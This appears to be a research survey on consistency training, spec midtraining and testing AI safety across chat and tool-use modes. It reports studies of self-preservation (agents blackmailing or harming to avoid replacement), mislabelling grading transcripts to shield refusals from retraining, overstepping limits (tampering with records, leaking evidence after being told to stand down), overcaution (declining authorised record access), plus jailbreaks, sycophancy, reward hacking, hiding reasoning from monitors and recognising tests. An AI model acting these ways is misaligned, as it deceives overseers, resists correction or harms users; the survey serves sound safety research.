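Consistency training uses a model's good behaviour on one prompt as the training target for another. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to each wrapped request with the exact refusal it had given to the plain one. Nobody has to write the correct answers, and the training data stays up to date because it comes from the current model.

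The Google DeepMind researchers used this method to cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its text. Averaged over two sets of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 5.7% after training to match text and 38.1% after training to match activations. But the model trained to match text answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the one trained to match activations answered 88.3%.

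All the Gemini runs had reasoning off, and the jailbreak tests involved no tools, so the consistency was only across prompts within one mode. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) came a little closer to training across modes. In one of its seven methods, the model answers a question plainly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then in JSON, and is trained only on cases where the plain answer agrees with at least one of the others. The JSON looks like a tool call, but no software acts on it. The researchers measured how much misbehaviour remained after training, not whether answers in the three formats had become more alike.

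Africa and Mani's main result is that consistency training can make some misbehaviour worse. They started with models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training usually made reward hacking and emergent misalignment rarer, but it reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in only 25% of 174 runs and usually made it worse. They think this is because sycophancy is a stable habit, so when a model flatters the user in every version of an answer, its answers are already consistent and the training reinforces the flattery. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour, a separate score for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

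Agreement may not be what helped in the cases that improved. When the researchers trained models on their own answers without checking for agreement, reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell about as often as with the check. Sycophancy worsened mainly in base models, and hardly at all in Llama models that had already been through ordinary assistant training. A developer who wants to use chat as the reference for other modes should therefore get chat behavior right first.

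Copying text between modes can also teach the model to leave authorised work undone, which GPT-5.5 already did too often in AgentBoundary. Suppose Anna Berg's own doctor, with an approval on file, asks for her record. In chat, where the model has no database tool, it correctly replies that it can't open the record. Training it to give the same reply when it has the tool would teach it not to open a record it is allowed to open.

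Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, offer a method that might avoid this. They found that standard consistency training taught models to stop mentioning a misleading hint that was still swaying their answers, which makes reasoning traces less useful for monitoring. Their alternative matches only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model answers each version of a prompt 128 times, and each answer earns

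reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

T is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of answers to this version that show it, and p_ref is the share for the reference version.

For modes, the behaviour could be avoiding harm, with chat as the reference. Suppose a model avoids harm on some request in 90% of chat answers but only 50% of runs with tools. A safe run with tools gets a reward of −(0.5 − 0.9)(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and an unsafe one gets −0.2. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so a refusal in chat and an agent's decision to stop and ask for approval can count as the same behaviour. Matching behaviour is much closer to applying a shared standard than copying text is.

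Imran and colleagues suggest using the method across response formats, but they tested it only on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. On types of hints absent from the training data, it matched the standard method for Llama 3.1 8B and outperformed it for GPT-OSS-20B. None of these three studies trained a model to be consistent between chat and tool use.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

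One reason to rely on principles is that training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chat advice nearly eliminated its misconduct as an agent, although adding unused tool definitions to its training also helped. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, describes a way to control what a model learns from such examples. Before fine-tuning, the model trains on synthetic documents about its specification (a document like Anthropic's constitution) and the reasons behind it.

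A toy experiment shows why the reasons behind a behaviour matter in training. Researchers trained two copies of a Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The chats fitted either explanation, but afterwards the first model favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

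For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained models on documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations. They then tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do harm to prevent it.

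Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Chats with written reasoning but without the documents reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. The chats contained no long tasks with tools, so the results add to the evidence that lessons from chat can carry over to an agent. The documents may mostly reduce the number of chats needed, since misconduct in Qwen3 32B also fell close to zero without the documents when there were enough chats with reasoning.

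Explaining the rules worked better than only stating them. Models trained on a bare list of five rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with detailed subrules added, and 2% with explanations added instead.

These results are narrower than they might seem. The specification already addresses the motive that the test tries to provoke, so the model faces a familiar moral problem in a new mode. The test also covers only the agent's own misconduct, so a model that accepts being replaced might still fetch Anna Berg's record for someone who shouldn't have it.

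OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is more discouraging. It used the fictional scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs behave well or badly. One copy of a model the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on as many about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios, the copy trained on good AIs did best and the one trained on bad AIs did worst, but on realistic agent tests the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. On most chat tests, the copy trained on bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on good AIs.

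The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs in general, not explanations of the model's own rules, and OpenAI left out later safety training to isolate the stories' effect. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did far less than documents combined with chat examples. A developer probably needs both, and OpenAI's result is a reason to check that the effect survives later training.

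### New failures in summer 2026

Newer Claude models all pass the blackmail test, so tests with new temptations better show how broadly Anthropic's fixes apply. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues described four kinds of failure in simulated agent work. One occurred in the AI lab scenario, where some models overrode their team.

In another scenario, the agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company and has quietly paid himself $35,000. He asks the agent to help hide this from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors the misleading figure, then discovered the payment and warned them from Marcus's laptop after he had told it to stop. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out both helping to hide the payment and acting as a vigilante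 to expose it.

The Claude models did much worse at grading. They had to label transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to maintain a system for surveillance of citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Opus 4.8 read in the prompt that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said this about the "compliant" label instead, the error rate was 3.3%, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same. Even with an option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls. With a stricter definition of the label, it labelled 92.2% of transcripts correctly.

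Unlike the other scenarios, this was a single question with no tools. In a small agent version, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, compared with 62.2% and 82.2% of the single questions. The prompts differ too much for a precise comparison, but the failure clearly occurs in both modes, so consistency between modes does not guarantee good behaviour. The models seem to have carried a moral objection from one mode to the other, but not the constitution's limit on how to act on it, which would have led them to object openly or decline.

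Sometimes the developer hasn't settled what the model should do, and training in every mode can't fix that. In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 plays an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic about to publish a misleading safety claim. Claude raises the problem internally, and the company's leaders tell it to stand down. After the company publishes the claim and Claude's emails to outsiders are blocked, Claude gives a nervous employee the evidence and drafts her message to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues find the constitution ambiguous here. Under it, hiding risks from the public is an illegitimate use of power, but Claude should also prefer caution to drastic action.

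These results can't measure how much any one repair helped, because the study doesn't compare models with and without it. The researchers also searched harder for failures in some models than in others. But a perfect score on the blackmail test didn't guarantee that a model would behave well under other temptations. That score may also depend partly on the model recognising the test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, after which its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

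### Testing each mode before release

To test this directly, Nawal and colleagues propose training matched models on written refusals only, on decisions about tool calls only, and on both, with the same amount of training. Until someone runs this experiment, developers can't know in advance which lessons will carry over, so they have to measure behaviour in every mode that users will have. Gupta and colleagues conclude that testing refusals in chat alone overestimates how safe a model is with tools.

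Such a test would run the final weights on matched requests, both harmful and harmless, with reasoning on and off, with tools, and in the harnesses that customers will use. It has to score both the calls and the text, because a model can give a harmful answer without calling a tool, or call a tool while refusing in writing. In Nawal and colleagues' main experiment, Mistral 7B fetched a web page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67.2% of the requests ended in a harmful response. Across all seven of their models, 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal.

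Developers should report results for each mode and the share of requests that fail in at least one mode. After DuoAlign, Qwen3.5 4B's two modes differed by only 2.8 points, but 32.4% of the hard requests still failed in at least one mode.

Tests also need enough runs to detect rare failures. If a model never fails in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each mode and kind of request. Developers also need to repeat the test after further training and after changes to the harness, because the harness may supply protections such as PING's opening words.

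Testing by mode could also show whether principles carry over. A developer could leave one mode out of safety training and test the model in that mode before release. If the model does as well there as in the other modes, the principles have carried over, at least for the requests tested. If it does worse, the developer knows to train that mode next.
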